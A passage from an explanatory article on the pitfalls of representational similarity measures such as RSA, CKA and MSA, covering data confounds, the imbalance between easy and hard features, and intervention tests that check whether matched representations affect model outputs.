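*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example of a representation whose geometry doesn't reveal the computation it supports. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers, and decrypting any intermediate result gives the corresponding result in the ordinary calculation. The encrypted numbers are designed to look unrelated to the originals, so comparing their geometry would miss that the two calculations match. Lampinen and colleagues note that this method is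 usually too slow for practical use. The example shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not that it is likely in trained networks.

### Similarity that comes from the data

Scores also depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two artificial systems that process points in a plane. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between two points, and the other's depend on the angle between them, measured from the origin. For two clusters of inputs centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the systems' similarity tables correlate strongly, because the clusters are far apart in both distance and angle. For clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), the same systems' tables have a low correlation, because the clusters are far apart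 but lie in the same direction from the origin.

They then tested image classifiers with ten classes, adding to each image a single pixel whose location indicated its class. They placed the pixels so that classes represented far apart in an ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the image. Networks trained on these images classified them almost perfectly but performed near chance without the pixel, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects. When the pixel was present, their RSA scores with the ordinary network were about as high as those between two ordinary networks. Other pixel arrangements gave much lower scores, although those networks also relied entirely on the pixel.

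The researchers also trained networks on images with a small patch instead of a pixel, and these matched recordings from a macaque visual area as well as ordinary classifiers did. In a final experiment with human brain data, they chose the pixel locations by category instead of from the recordings. They placed the pixels for animate categories near each other, and those for faces closer together than those for bodies. Networks trained on these images again matched the brain data as well as ordinary classifiers did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well. Many natural features could follow the same hierarchy, since cats and dogs are more alike than cats and aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture.

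The brain comparisons are less realistic than they may appear because the monkeys and people had seen the original images, while the networks scored well only on images with the added pixel or patch. The scores would have been low if both systems had seen the same original images. The argument still applies to natural confounds, which would be present for both systems, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown such confounds in existing studies.

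They recommend testing more datasets, running controlled experiments and combining several methods. Combining methods helps only if the methods can give different results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains why RSA and CKA scores usually rise and fall together, and shows that a CKA close to 1 implies a close Procrustes match. High scores on all three are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

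Comparing metrics can avoid this problem when the researcher changes one property at a time. If the researcher can rotate an object while keeping the added pixel fixed, a network that uses only the pixel will barely respond, and its metric will show this. But if shape and texture change together in a slice of blended photographs, a layer that responds only to shape can have the same metric as one that responds only to texture.

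Researchers can also use RSA with controlled changes to the inputs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a version that gives one model the original inputs and the other a mixture of original and altered inputs. If altering a property sharply reduces the RSA score, the models' agreement depended on that property.

### Easy features and hard features

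A network can also represent some features it computes much more strongly than others. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained to report two independent features of its input, one a linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear function. It learned both perfectly. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although the network reported both with the same kind of output.

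This imbalance distorted comparisons. Under RSA, a network trained on both features appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, but very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another test, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The researchers give two reasons for the imbalance. Networks usually learn easy features earlier, and there are more ways to represent a hard feature, so each training run may produce a different representation.

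Intrinsic measures have an advantage here because the spectral ratio compares relative stretches, so it does not favour the feature with the most variance. Suppose two continuous features have metrics diag(10, 1) in one layer and diag(10, 0.01) in another, so that the other layer barely encodes the second, harder feature. If the features vary equally and independently, CKA is 0.995, but the MSA similarity is 0.1.

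The drawback is that MSA would still give 0.1 in this calculation if the weakly represented feature had no effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance introduces its own bias, since many components of a representation are just noise. In their network with two outputs, only two directions of the last hidden layer can affect behaviour.

### Testing a difference by intervention

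An intervention can test whether a match between two networks has any effect on their outputs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies a map that translates one model's activations into another's. Adding a random rotation to the map ruined the translation (R² fell to about −0.96) but left the models' CKA unchanged, because CKA does not depend on the map. The researchers then changed an activation in one model, translated the change into the other and compared the effects on the two outputs. The genuine map passed this test in all four configurations, and every false map they tried failed it.

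*Model Alignment Search* (2025) also swaps information between models, by replacing the part of one model's activation that represents a variable, such as a count of objects, with the corresponding part from another model. If both models use the variable in the same way, the receiving model should continue from the new count. Two models can have a high RSA or CKA score even if this swap fails.

A translation that looks accurate may still have no effect. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained networks to translate activations between language models, and could identify the correct one of 20 questions from the translated activations 45 to 50% of the time. When he inserted them while the receiving model wrote text, only one of three model pairs showed a significant effect, at 23.3% against 0% for a control.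 This is weak evidence because each pair had only 30 trials, and the two failures may reflect the way he inserted the activations.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions can also miss features, because researchers usually intervene on those they have already found. A strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, making one mechanism look like the only one.

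A difference between two metrics at least suggests a testable hypothesis about which input changes a layer amplifies. A researcher can find the input changes with the largest and smallest relative stretch, apply them to both networks and compare the outputs, as Feather and colleagues did with image classifiers. Manifold steering, by contrast, mainly tests positions.

The rescaled ReLU unit shows how two interventions can separate the possible explanations. Suppose the original layer has the metric diag(1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1 for its first unit. Two other layers both have the metric diag(100, 1), but one has reduced that outgoing weight to 0.1 and the other has kept it at 1:

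| Intervention | Original | Rescaled, outgoing weight 0.1 | Amplified, outgoing weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase x₁ by 0.1 | Output changes by 0.1 | Output changes by 0.1 | Output changes by 1 |
| Increase the first unit's activation by 1 | Output changes by 1 | Output changes by 0.1 | Output changes by 1 |

The rescaled and amplified networks both have an MSA distance of 0.9 from the original. The rescaled network computes the same function as the original, but its output is less sensitive to disturbances in the hidden unit, whereas the amplified network computes a different function.
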